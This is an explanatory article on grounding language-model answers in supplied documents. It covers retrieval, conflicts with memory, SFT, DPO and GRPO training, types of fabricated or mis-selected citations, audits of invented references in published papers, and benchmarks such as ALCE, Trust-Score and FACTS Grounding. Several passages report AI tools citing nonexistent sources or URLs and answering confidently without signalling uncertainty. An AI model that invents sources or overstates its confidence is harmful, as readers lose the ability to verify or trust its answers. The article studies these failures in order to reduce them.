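# Training language models to answer only from supplied documents and to cite real sources

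## What does it mean to answer only from supplied documents?

A large language model is a program that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It usually answers questions fluently, but the reader cannot tell from the answer where a fact came from. Many products therefore put documents into the model's input along with the question. They instruct the model to answer from those documents and to cite the one that supports each statement. Search assistants do this with web pages, help desks with product manuals, and law firms with case files.

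The supplied context is the documents in the model's input, whether a search system fetched them or a user pasted them in. An answer is grounded if the supplied context supports every factual statement in it. Parametric memory is what the model can state from training alone, and is named after the parameters (the numerical weights) that store it.

### The task

*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as answering a question from a given set of documents. The model's response is a series of statements, each with a set of citations to those documents. If the documents do not contain enough information to answer the question, the correct response is to say that they hold no answer.

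Whether a question is answerable depends on the supplied documents as well as the question. "What is the capital of France?" is unanswerable if the documents only cover cheese-making, even if the model learned the answer in training.

Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, give a very similar definition but add that the model must cite the relevant documents even for facts it already holds in parametric memory, because the citations exist so that a reader can verify the response. They require corroborative support, which means it must be true to say "according to these documents, the statement is true." They distinguish this from contributive attribution, which identifies the parts of the input that changed the model's output. The task requires only corroborative support, so a model can meet the definition even if the cited document had no influence on what it wrote.

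### An example

Tarvenia is an invented country. The question is "When did the city museum in Tarvenia's capital reopen?", and the supplied context has four documents:

- [1] The city museum in Port Halsa, on Tarvenia's coast, reopened in 2011 after a fire.
- [2] Dorvik is the capital of Tarvenia and the seat of its parliament.
- [3] Tarvenia's railways carried nine million passengers last year.
- [4] The city museum in Dorvik closed for repairs in 2014 and reopened in 2019.

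Suppose the model correctly writes "The city museum in Tarvenia's capital reopened in 2019." The sentence's value to the reader still depends on the citation numbers that follow it.

| Citation after the sentence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| [2][4] | Good. The two documents together establish the statement. |
| [4] | Incomplete. Nothing in [4] identifies Dorvik as the capital. |
| [1] | Mis-selected. The document is real but concerns a museum in another city. |
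| [7] | Fabricated. The supplied context has no document [7]. |

The example is modeled on one in Buchmann and Gurevych, where the question concerns a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one document names Kinshasa as the capital, and another dates a coup there. They use their example to distinguish citation failures from response failures, which earlier evaluations had combined. A model that answers "2019" and cites only [4] has a citation failure, because better citations would fix the problem. A model that takes the date from [1] and answers "2011" has a response failure, because no combination of the four documents supports that year.

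Deleting document [2] leaves the date in [4], but nothing in the supplied context then connects Dorvik with the capital, so the correct response becomes an abstention. With a real country, the deletion might go unnoticed, because a model with the capital in its parametric memory could fill the gap without any sign that it had done so. Using an invented country prevents this. Buchmann and Gurevych did the same in one of their test sets, replacing the entities in an existing set of yes-or-no questions with fictional ones.

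### Retrieval and memory

In most systems a search component chooses the documents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave this arrangement its name, usually shortened to RAG. The retriever converted the question into a vector and found the few closest matches among the stored vectors of 21 million hundred-word chunks of Wikipedia. A generator (BART, a model with 400 million parameters) then received the question with the retrieved text and produced the answer. One advantage was that an engineer could update the system by replacing the Wikipedia index, without retraining the generator.

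The system Lewis and colleagues built was not confined to its retrieved documents. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, it correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage over older systems, which could only copy text from the documents and would have scored zero on these questions. Some of the correct answers may have come from clues in the documents. The others came from parametric memory, meaning what the model learned in training, and would count as errors under a rule that confines the model to its documents.

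A model can draw on both retrieved documents and what it learned in training within a single phrase. When the system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, one retrieved document strongly influenced the word "Sun", but the influence of any particular document then faded for the rest of *The Sun Also Rises*. Given the opening words, BART completed the title without any retrieved documents.

This happens because a language model computes the probability of every possible next token from its parameters and its entire input, with no separate channel for documents. The instruction "use only these documents" is part of that input, so it changes the probabilities but cannot remove the effect of training on the parameters.

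In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) measured how well such an instruction works. They asked each of six models about a fact in several phrasings and kept the fact only if the model gave the same answer each time. Then they supplied a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. If a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder from an asteroid ejection, the plausible contradiction attributed them to the pull of Mars's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

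In one task, the instructions were to ignore prior beliefs and use only the passage. All six models did worse when the passage contradicted their beliefs. GPT-5.2 (December 2025 version), the only proprietary model tested, had the largest gap, scoring about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on ones that agreed with its beliefs. One proprietary model is weak evidence about frontier models, but the result does count against the idea that the problem goes away with scale. The conflict hardly mattered when the task was only to copy out the relevant sentence.

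A supplied passage can also pull a model away from its memory. When GPT-5.2 was told to answer from memory and treat the passage as a distraction, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction, and 71.8% with an absurd one. Whether a model follows its memory or the passage therefore depends on the task and on how believable the passage is. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) likewise describes models as inconsistent in how they settle such conflicts.

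### The strict rule and the looser one

"Answer from the documents" can mean that the model must use nothing outside the supplied context or, more loosely, that it may add outside knowledge if it labels it as such. Sim and colleagues' definition is strict because it requires the model to abstain when the documents are insufficient, even if it could have answered from memory.

The strict rule suits questions whose answers depend on the documents, such as what this lease obliges the tenant to do, what this shop's returns policy is, or what a patient's record contains. General knowledge is a hazard here because the model may add a clause that is common in leases but absent from this one, and a reader will struggle to spot it because it tends to be plausible. The rule also makes sense when the documents are newer than the model's training data, since what it learned in training is likely to be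 out of date.

The looser rule suits questions about the world, where the documents are only evidence and may be incomplete or wrong. Sun and colleagues give the example of a literature review, because a reviewer has to combine background knowledge with papers published after the model's training ended. One of their tasks comes close to the looser rule. The model receives a passage that contradicts its memory and has to report both answers and explain the disagreement.

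A drawback of the strict rule is that a grounded answer can be false. One passage in the same study recommends motor oil for a toothache, and a grounded summary of that passage would repeat the advice. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) addresses this problem. It cites evaluations in which models adopted wrong retrieved statements although their own memory was correct, and sometimes did worse than with no retrieval at all. Its remedy is to train the model to fall back on memory when the retrieved text is unreliable, which seems sensible for a web search assistant but would be a defect in a tool for reading leases.

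The strict rule also can't be followed literally, because a model needs its training to parse a sentence. Sun and colleagues concede that even their passage-only task may draw indirectly on knowledge stored in the model's parameters. Under a workable reading of the rule, the model may use its memory to interpret the documents but not to add facts to them. For example, it may use its knowledge of language to recognize that "reopened in 2019" answers a question beginning with "when", but it needs document [2] to state that Dorvik is the capital.

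A developer can write either rule into the prompt, but the wording has a limited effect. When Sun and colleagues made the instruction stronger or weaker in their memory-only task, the scores changed, but agreeing and conflicting passages still ranked in the same order. Developers therefore also change the model's parameters.

### Three ways of training the behaviour

Post-training is the training that follows a language model's initial phase of next-token prediction. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a common recipe of supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each method adjusts the probability that the model gives to particular answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) shows that one formula covers all of these methods, which differ in where the answers come from and how much each answer changes the parameters.

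**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains a model on examples of good behaviour. In this example, the prompt is the question and four documents, and the response is the answer that cites [2][4]. Training raises the probability of every token in the response, weighting each equally. The method is simple and works well for teaching a format. But the training data contains only good answers, so nothing in it marks an answer citing only [4] as worse than one citing [2][4].

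**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** supplies that comparison. Older methods first trained a separate reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high predicted scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the preference pairs can train the language model directly. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same prompt, the quantity to minimise is

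loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here π(y) is the probability that the current model gives to an answer, and π₀(y) is the probability under a frozen reference copy, usually the model after SFT. The logistic function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the constant β controls how closely the model stays to the reference copy. Lowering the loss makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

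If the preferred answer is "…reopened in 2019 [2][4]" and the rejected answer is "…reopened in 2019 [4]", the two are identical up to the first document number. That shared part cancels when DPO subtracts the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's, so the whole update falls on the choice of citations. DPO is limited by its fixed set of pairs. The model generates no new answers during training, so any bad habit missing from the pairs goes uncorrected.

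**Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)** is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model does generate its own answers and the training process scores them. The score can come from a learned reward model, as it did in *DeepSeekMath*, where the method first appeared. It can also be a verifiable reward, which a program computes with a fixed check. The older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how good an answer to a given question was likely to be. GRPO replaces that network with an average. For each question the model samples a group of G answers, the checker gives them rewards r₁ to r_G, and each answer's advantage is

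Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then makes the tokens in an answer more likely if the answer has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative advantage. *DeepSeekMath* also limits the size of each step and penalises the model for differing from a reference model.

Suppose the model answers the museum question eight times, the group size that Sim and colleagues use, and a simple checker awards 1 for the correct year with citations [2][4] and 0 for anything else. Two answers pass, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which is about +1.73 for each passing answer and −0.58 for each failing one. If only one answer had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes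 more weight.

If all eight answers fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and the update is zero. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate that a group of G answers, each with success probability p, is unanimous with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. A model that cites both museum documents 5% of the time would get no update from about two in every three groups of eight. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, they put the unanimous share at 44% for groups of eight. Of the two GRPO variants in the title, Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards unanimous groups.

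Reinforcement learning can do little to improve citations until the model sometimes gets them right by itself. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed and repaired training runs, Verma (2026) therefore starts with supervised fine-tuning, then adds partial credit to the reward if scores stay at zero.

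## In what ways do models invent or mis-select sources?

A training reward can discourage a bad citation only if the checker can distinguish it from a good one. The table below shows six kinds of bad citation for the Tarvenia museum question, whose correct answer is "The city museum in Tarvenia's capital reopened in 2019 [2][4]."

| Error | Example | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Source does not exist | "…2019", citing a book called *Museums of Tarvenia* that nobody wrote | Search catalogues and bibliographic databases |
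| Identifier is absent from the supplied set | "…2019 [7]" | Compare the number with the list of documents |
| Source does not support the statement | "…2019 [3]", where [3] is about railways | Read the document against the statement |
| Source is about the wrong entity | "…2011 [1]", where [1] is about the museum in Port Halsa | Check which museum the document describes |
| Set of sources is incomplete | "…2019 [4]" | Check whether the cited documents are enough together |
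| Set contains a redundant source | "…2019 [2][3][4]" | Remove each document and see whether the rest are still enough |

Models sometimes fabricate citations, giving a source that does not exist or an identifier that matches no document. A program can often catch these errors with a simple lookup. Models also mis-select sources, citing a document that is irrelevant or about the wrong entity. These errors are harder to catch because a person or another model has to read the document.

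In Buchmann and Gurevych's terms, only "2011 [1]" is a response failure, and the other five examples are citation failures. Either kind of failure can involve the same document, since "2019 [1]" would be a sound answer with a mis-selected citation.

The presence of citations is weak evidence that an answer is right. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared three commercial services that answer from retrieved documents. One of them, CustomGPT.ai, attached citations to 98% of its wrong answers and to 11% of the responses in which it declined to answer.

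### How common is each error?

The most direct measurements are of nonexistent sources. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models write 375,440 references across 40 areas of computer science. They searched for each title in bibliographic databases and then on the web, and counted the reference as invalid if no title they found was more than 90% similar. Depending on the model, between 14.23% and 94.93% of the references were invalid. The cut-off seems reasonable, since only 0.4% of references taken from real papers failed it. But the models wrote these references from parametric memory, so the rates do not apply to a model that has documents in its input.

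Many invented references are partly real. According to *CiteCheck* (2026), a reference may have the right title but a corrupted year or DOI (an article's permanent identifier), or a real identifier attached to unrelated details. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) gives the example of a 2025 conference paper that cites a nonexistent article on AI for language learning. The article's title links to a real paper about a text encoder, so a reader who only checked that the link worked would not notice the error.

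A model choosing from a numbered list makes the equivalent error when it cites a number that is not on the list. There is no well-established rate for this error alone, or for incomplete or redundant sets of documents. An incomplete set is more serious than a redundant one, because the reader cannot verify the answer from it, whereas a redundant document only wastes the reader's time. Incomplete sets are more likely when a question takes several steps, since each step may need its own document.

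Most evidence on cited sources that do not support the statement is indirect. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) measured how many answers contained claims that the retrieved evidence did not support. The best system, which combined GPT-5 with a keyword search method called BM25, had such claims in 20.1% of its answers on the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and 8.33% on a second set of questions, called CIVIL. Systems built on the much smaller Llama 3 8B reached 48.3% and 45.8%. These rates count answers, not individual citations, so they only roughly indicate how often a citation fails. Most of the faulty claims were missing from the evidence rather than contradicted by it, and they were often the only unsupported claim in an answer, which makes them easy to overlook. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) similarly argues that in academic writing, a plausible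 claim with a legitimate reference can hide an inaccuracy.

*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) measured the wrong-entity error in clinical question answering, in which a system asked about drug X presents trial evidence about drug Y as though it concerned X. Every claim comes from a real document, so the response can pass automated checks for hallucination and for genuine citations. Across 13 models, the error rate ranged from 8% to 87% under the most adversarial conditions. Models fine-tuned on medical text were not safer, with rates of up to 86.7%.

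Those conditions were designed to provoke the error. In a deployed system, Caruzzo and colleagues found it in 7.8% of cases across 740 drug-disease pairs, and in 13.6% for recently approved drugs. These figures are probably more useful to anyone running such a system, although they describe only one product.

Caruzzo and colleagues also removed the entity-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. The wrong-entity errors disappeared, but the models made up evidence instead. This suggests that the root problem is that the models answer when they should decline, using whatever material is available. Filtering the other drug's results out of the documents would therefore only change the form of the error. A separate check on whether the evidence applies to the drug in the question worked much better, catching 98.7% of the errors with a precision of 97.0%.

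A related experiment in *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) found that a model copied findings from retrieved reports even when they were mismatched. The model wrote reports on 100 chest X-ray studies, with and without retrieved reports to draw on. Without them, its clinical F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.201. Relevant reports raised it to 0.402, and mismatched reports lowered it to 0.043. The model copied retrieved findings at a rate of 91% when the reports were relevant and 100% when they were mismatched.

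### Why do models make these errors?

References follow a rigid pattern of names, year, title and venue. As Xu and colleagues explain, a model learns which surnames, title words and conference names tend to occur together in a field. It can then combine them into a reference to a work that was not in its training data. For example, "Vaswani" is a common surname in machine-learning references and "NeurIPS" is a common venue. Next-token prediction favours likely combinations and includes no step that checks whether the work exists.

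Data from published papers fit this explanation. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the names in references that appeared to be invented. When a name matched a real researcher, that person had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers named in comparable genuine references. Prolific authors appear more often in training data, so a model is more likely to produce their names. However, the names in invented references were 22.2% less likely to match any existing profile, and the senior researcher was less consistently listed last.

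A model given a numbered list of documents no longer has to recall titles, but it can still cite the wrong number. This error is harder for a reader to notice than a garbled title, because a number carries no information about the document's content and [3] looks as normal as [4]. To get the number right, the model has to connect its statement with a passage and the passage with its label, which may be thousands of tokens away in a long input. This is harder when several documents are similar.

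URLs and DOIs are long, and one wrong character can break them. They also have predictable parts, such as a publisher's domain or a date, which a model can complete in the same way it completes a reference. Research agents, which browse the web over many steps, also invent URLs.

A model may also invent or mis-select a source because it writes a statement from parametric memory and adds a citation afterwards, or because grading schemes often reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

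Some invented references reach a paper indirectly. Sakai and colleagues note that authors may copy references that already contain errors from Google Scholar or reference managers. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of apparently non-existent works in Google Scholar, which lists them because other papers cite them. A system that answers from retrieved papers could therefore repeat an invented reference even if it follows its documents exactly.

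### Can models detect their own invented references?

If a model learned about a paper in training, it should be able to name the authors. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, used this idea to test GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2. They asked each model for five titles on each of 200 computer-science topics, and labelled a title as invented if a web search for the exact title returned nothing. Four computer scientists checked a sample of 100 titles from GPT-4, and each agreed with the search-based labels on at least 99.

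Agrawal and colleagues then questioned each model, without a search engine, about the titles it had generated. In the direct method, they asked whether the paper existed, repeated the question ten times, and used the share of "yes" answers as a score. In the indirect method, they asked who wrote the paper in three separate sessions and measured how far the lists of authors overlapped. They took this idea from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open-ended questions. In one illustration, a model confirms that a survey of communication complexity exists but names completely different authors from one session to the next.

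The models often gave inconsistent authors for invented references and accurate authors for real ones. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that a model may already have enough information to avoid inventing some references, so changing how it generates text could help even without changing its training. But the test measures how familiar the model is with a reference, so it may reject a real paper that was rare in the training data.

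These results are dated because they concern models from 2023 and earlier. More recent systems look references up. *CiteCheck* first searches for the real publication that a reference most likely refers to, then uses a language model to compare the two. A matching title isn't enough, since the authors or identifier may still be wrong. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* mentions CiteAudit, another open-source checker, whose results showed that commercial language models were poor at catching their own reference errors. Asking a model whether its reference is real therefore can't replace searching for it.

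### How many invented references reach published papers?

Two large audits in 2026 tried to count invented references. Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each title in an index built from two scholarly databases. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles, and searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

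Some genuine references never match a database entry, usually because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated hallucination from the overall rate of unmatched references, rather than classifying individual references as invented. They took the rate before language models came into wide use as a baseline and attributed the later excess to hallucination. By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025.

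Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the other audit as a letter to *The Lancet*. It covered papers that entered PubMed Central's Open Access collection between January 2023 and February 2026, and identified 4,046 of their 97.1 million references as fabricated, across 2,810 papers. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), software compared each reference with the bibliographic record for its identifier, filtered out likely false alarms, and searched four databases for the rest. A reference counted as fabricated only if none of them contained it. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

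The two counts differ widely even for the same archive. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated citations in PubMed Central alone in a single month, apparently scaled up from their 10% sample. The difference in dates explains only a little of the gap. The Lancet audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. At about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, or a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' 0.27%.

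Much of the gap probably comes from the references that the Lancet audit left out. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that the audit kept only references with a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%. An invented article has no PubMed record, so a reference to it would have an identifier only if an author, a model or a publisher's software had attached one that belonged to something else. The excluded references may well include most of the invented articles.

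The Lancet audit also applied a stricter test to each reference. In validation, 91% of the references this test flagged were fabricated (its precision). But as Practical Neurology notes, the validation did not estimate recall, so the number of fabricated references the test missed is unknown.

Zhao and colleagues' method has the opposite weakness, because it could count any other change that made references harder to match after 2022. Two smaller studies, in which people checked the suspicious references by hand, show that title matching can produce many false alarms. Sakai and colleagues searched 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. They found 2,950 papers with at least one suspicious reference, but confirmed an invented one in only 295. Xu and colleagues flagged 2,530 references in papers from eight AI and security venues and confirmed 739 as invalid.

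Subtracting a baseline removes these false alarms if their rate stays constant. Zhao and colleagues also found larger excesses in papers with more linguistic signs of AI-assisted writing, which supports their interpretation. Their estimate therefore probably better reflects the scale of the problem, while the figure of 4,046 is closer to a minimum.

The studies found that the problem has grown. Sakai and colleagues confirmed invented references in 20 conference papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, an increase from 0.28% to 2.59% of papers. At EMNLP 2025 the share was 3.7%. Sakai and colleagues consider their counts a lower bound, partly because they followed up only references that appeared to cite arXiv or the field's own conferences. In Xu and colleagues' sample, the share of papers with an invalid reference rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025.

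How much of the increase is due to language models is less certain. Topaz and colleagues could not determine the cause, and mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) as other possibilities. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports criticism of their audit. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, said the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, objected that it treated references essential to a paper's conclusions the same as incidental ones. He considered inaccurate or biased citations that are not wholly invented to be the bigger problem, which is a fair criticism of all these counts.

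These studies examine papers that people submitted, often after writing with AI help, so they don't measure how well a model answers from supplied documents. An author might have asked a chatbot for references without giving it any documents, removed the ones that looked wrong, and kept the rest. The 0.27% figure for PubMed Central is therefore much lower than the rates at which models invent references from memory, and it can't serve as an error rate for a grounded system.

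The studies show that human checking is a weak safeguard. In Xu and colleagues' survey of researchers, 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to publication and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated citations remained in the published versions.

### How well do AI search tools cite the news?

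The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight tools that search the web before they respond, which is closer to answering from documents (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave every tool an excerpt from each article, making 1,600 queries. Each tool had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and URL. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results.

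The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% incorrect, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. The errors included several of the types in the table:

- **Invented identifiers:** Of Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 cited URLs that led to error pages. More than half of Gemini's responses also cited fabricated or broken URLs, and Grok 3 often did so even when it had identified the right article.
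- **Wrong sources:** DeepSeek attributed 115 of its 200 excerpts to the wrong source.
- **Copies of the right source:** Some tools cited a republished version on a site such as Yahoo News. A reader could still verify the text there, but the original publisher lost the credit.

The tools also rarely expressed uncertainty. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, signalled a lack of confidence in only 15 of its 200 responses, and never declined to answer. Copilot was the only tool that declined more questions than it answered.

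These figures describe products from February 2025, and the researchers ran each query only once. They acknowledge that people may not normally use such tools to identify an article from an excerpt. The test also covers only the final response. If DeepSeek named the wrong article, its search may have failed to find the right one, or the model may have received the right one and cited another. Telling which happened requires a test in which the evaluator knows exactly which documents the model received.

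## How is a grounded answer scored?

An evaluator who knows which documents a model received still has to decide whether they support what it wrote. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defined the usual standard, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement s is attributable to a passage P if an ordinary reader would agree with "According to P, s." The corroborative support that Buchmann and Gurevych require is essentially the same test.

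Annotators have to interpret a statement in context before checking whether a passage supports it. Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". Annotators can't check that reply on its own, so they check its meaning in the conversation, which is that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage with his birth date and the album's release date supports this, although annotators have to do the subtraction.

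AIS does not ask whether the source is right, and Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of sources to separate measures.

Some cases are hard even for people. In one example, a passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement to be checked is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, and readers differ in how much they know. Trained annotators reached moderate to high agreement on conversational answers, summaries and descriptions of tables, so human verdicts are a good but imperfect standard for testing automatic graders.

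### Citation recall and precision

Human annotation is slow and expensive, so most benchmarks automate the test. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such benchmark, ALCE. ALCE takes 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), QAMPARI (questions whose answer is a list) and ELI5 (mostly how and why questions from a Reddit forum). The passages are 100 words long, and each sentence of an answer usually counts as one statement.

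The grader is an entailment model, a classifier that takes a passage P and a statement s and outputs φ(P, s), which is 1 if the passage supports the statement and 0 otherwise. Gao and colleagues used one called TRUE, which has 11 billion parameters.

**Citation recall** for a statement s is 1 if s has at least one citation and φ(all its cited passages joined together, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0. An answer's citation recall is the mean over its statements.

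**Citation precision** is a score for each citation. A citation c gets 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. It counts as irrelevant, or redundant, if both of these conditions hold:

- φ(c, s) = 0, so c does not support the statement alone.
- φ(the other cited passages, s) = 1, so the others support the statement without c.

The precision of an answer is the mean over its citations. If the entailment model makes no mistakes, the Tarvenia museum answers score as follows:

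| Answer | Recall | Precision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "…2019 [2][4]" | 1 | 1 | Neither document is enough alone, and removing either one breaks the support |
| "…2019 [2][3][4]" | 1 | 2/3 | [2] and [4] are enough without the railway document |
| "…2019 [4]" | 0 | 0 | Nothing identifies Dorvik as the capital |
| "…2019 [3]" | 0 | 0 | The document is about railways |
| "…2011 [1]" | 0 | 0 | The document is about the museum in Port Halsa |

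The zeros for [4] are harsh, because citing the railway document gets the same scores. A reader who follows [4] finds the right museum and date, and lacks only the document that names the capital.

The rule about irrelevant citations can also give odd results. Suppose the supplied context had a fifth document, "[5] The city museum in Dorvik, Tarvenia's capital, reopened in 2019." An answer citing [2][4][5] would have a precision of 1/3. Document [2] alone does not support the statement, and [4] and [5] together support it without [2], so [2] counts as irrelevant. Document [4] counts as irrelevant for the same reason. Yet [2] and [4] together confirm what [5] states, and a careful writer might well cite all three. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a case from ASQA in which ALCE's rule rejected a reasonable citation because it supported only part of the sentence.

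Gao and colleagues did not intend to penalise every extra source, since people often cite several to add credibility. They acknowledge that their automatic rule overlooks partial support. Human annotators could mark a citation as partly supporting a statement, and the citation earned a point if the cited passages together fully supported that statement. As a result, human precision scores were usually a little higher than the automatic ones.

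*ALiiCE* splits each sentence into its smallest claims and scores the citations for each claim separately. This helps when each half of a sentence has its own source, as in "Dorvik is the capital, and its museum reopened in 2019", but not when a single claim needs two documents, as in "The city museum in Tarvenia's capital reopened in 2019".

High citation scores do not show that an answer is useful. A system could return the top search result word for word, cite it, and get nearly perfect citation recall and precision. ALCE therefore also scores fluency and correctness. When Gao and colleagues returned the whole top result, it scored low on fluency because it was unnaturally long. Returning only the first two sentences fixed the length, but they scored low on correctness because they covered too little of the answer.

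### Trust-Score

ALCE's correctness score fits the strict rule poorly, because it compares the response with a list of reference answers whether or not the documents contain them. If a question has four reference answers and the documents contain two, a model that keeps to the documents cannot score above 50%, while one that adds the other two from parametric memory can reach 100%. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts only the reference answers that the documents support. A question is answerable if the documents support at least one.

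Trust-Score is the mean of three F1 scores. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is low if either is low.

- **Answer correctness:** Each response gets the share of the supported reference answers that it contains. Precision averages this share over the questions that the model answered, and recall averages it over the questions that were answerable.
- **Grounded refusals:** This is the mean of two F1 scores, one for choosing which questions to refuse and one for choosing which to answer.
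- **Grounded citations:** This is the F1 of ALCE's citation precision and recall.

A model that refuses every question scores very badly. In the ASQA test set, 610 questions are answerable and 338 are not. Refusing all 948 gives an F1 of 52.6 for refusals and 0 for answering, and the grounded-refusal score is the average of the two, 26.28. Correctness and citations both score 0 because the model has written no claims. The Trust-Score averages these three scores, giving 8.76, the same as Llama 2 7B got when Song and colleagues prompted it with two worked examples.

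On ASQA, a model that always answers has an F1 of 0 for refusals and 78.3 for answering, so its grounded-refusal score is 39.15. The unanswerable questions also lower its precision on correctness, where its F1 cannot exceed 78.3. Its citations could still be perfect, because a sentence can match its source without answering the question. Its maximum Trust-Score is therefore about 72.5, above the 70.14 of the best model that Song and colleagues trained. On ELI5, where only 207 of 1,000 questions are answerable, the maximum falls to about 50.5. The penalty for always answering depends heavily on the share of unanswerable questions in the test.

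In practice, models that always answer score well below these ceilings. A version of Llama 2 7B trained with an earlier method, FRONT, answered every question and scored 56.16 on ASQA and 30.51 on ELI5. The same model scored 67.51 and 44.39 after Song and colleagues trained it on examples that included refusals.

The three parts are worth examining separately because a model can score high on one of them while answering very few questions. Llama 3 8B, prompted without further training, answered only 1.48% of the ASQA questions. Its citation F1 was 86.5, but that reflects only the few answers it gave, and its Trust-Score was 39.36.

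### FACTS Grounding

ALCE and Trust-Score use short passages and numbered citations. FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024) uses long documents and does not score citations. Each of its 1,719 examples contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request (for example, to answer a question or write a summary), and an instruction to use only the document.

Judge models, which are language models that grade another model's answer, check whether each response addresses the request and whether the document supports everything in it that needs support. A response has to pass both checks, and a single unsupported claim fails the whole response, however long it is. In ALCE, by contrast, one unsupported sentence out of ten would reduce recall only to 90%.

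Scoring must include a check that the answer addresses the request, because vague answers are easy to ground. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. A model replies that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The financial report supports this reply, but the reply doesn't tell the user why revenue fell.

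The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the benchmark averaged their scores so that no single judge's bias would decide the result. Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 2 in December 2025. It has the same examples but a slightly different grading prompt and two new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. These are some of the scores that Cheng and colleagues report, with 95% confidence intervals:

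| Model | Score on version 2 (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 ± 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 ± 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 ± 2.1 |
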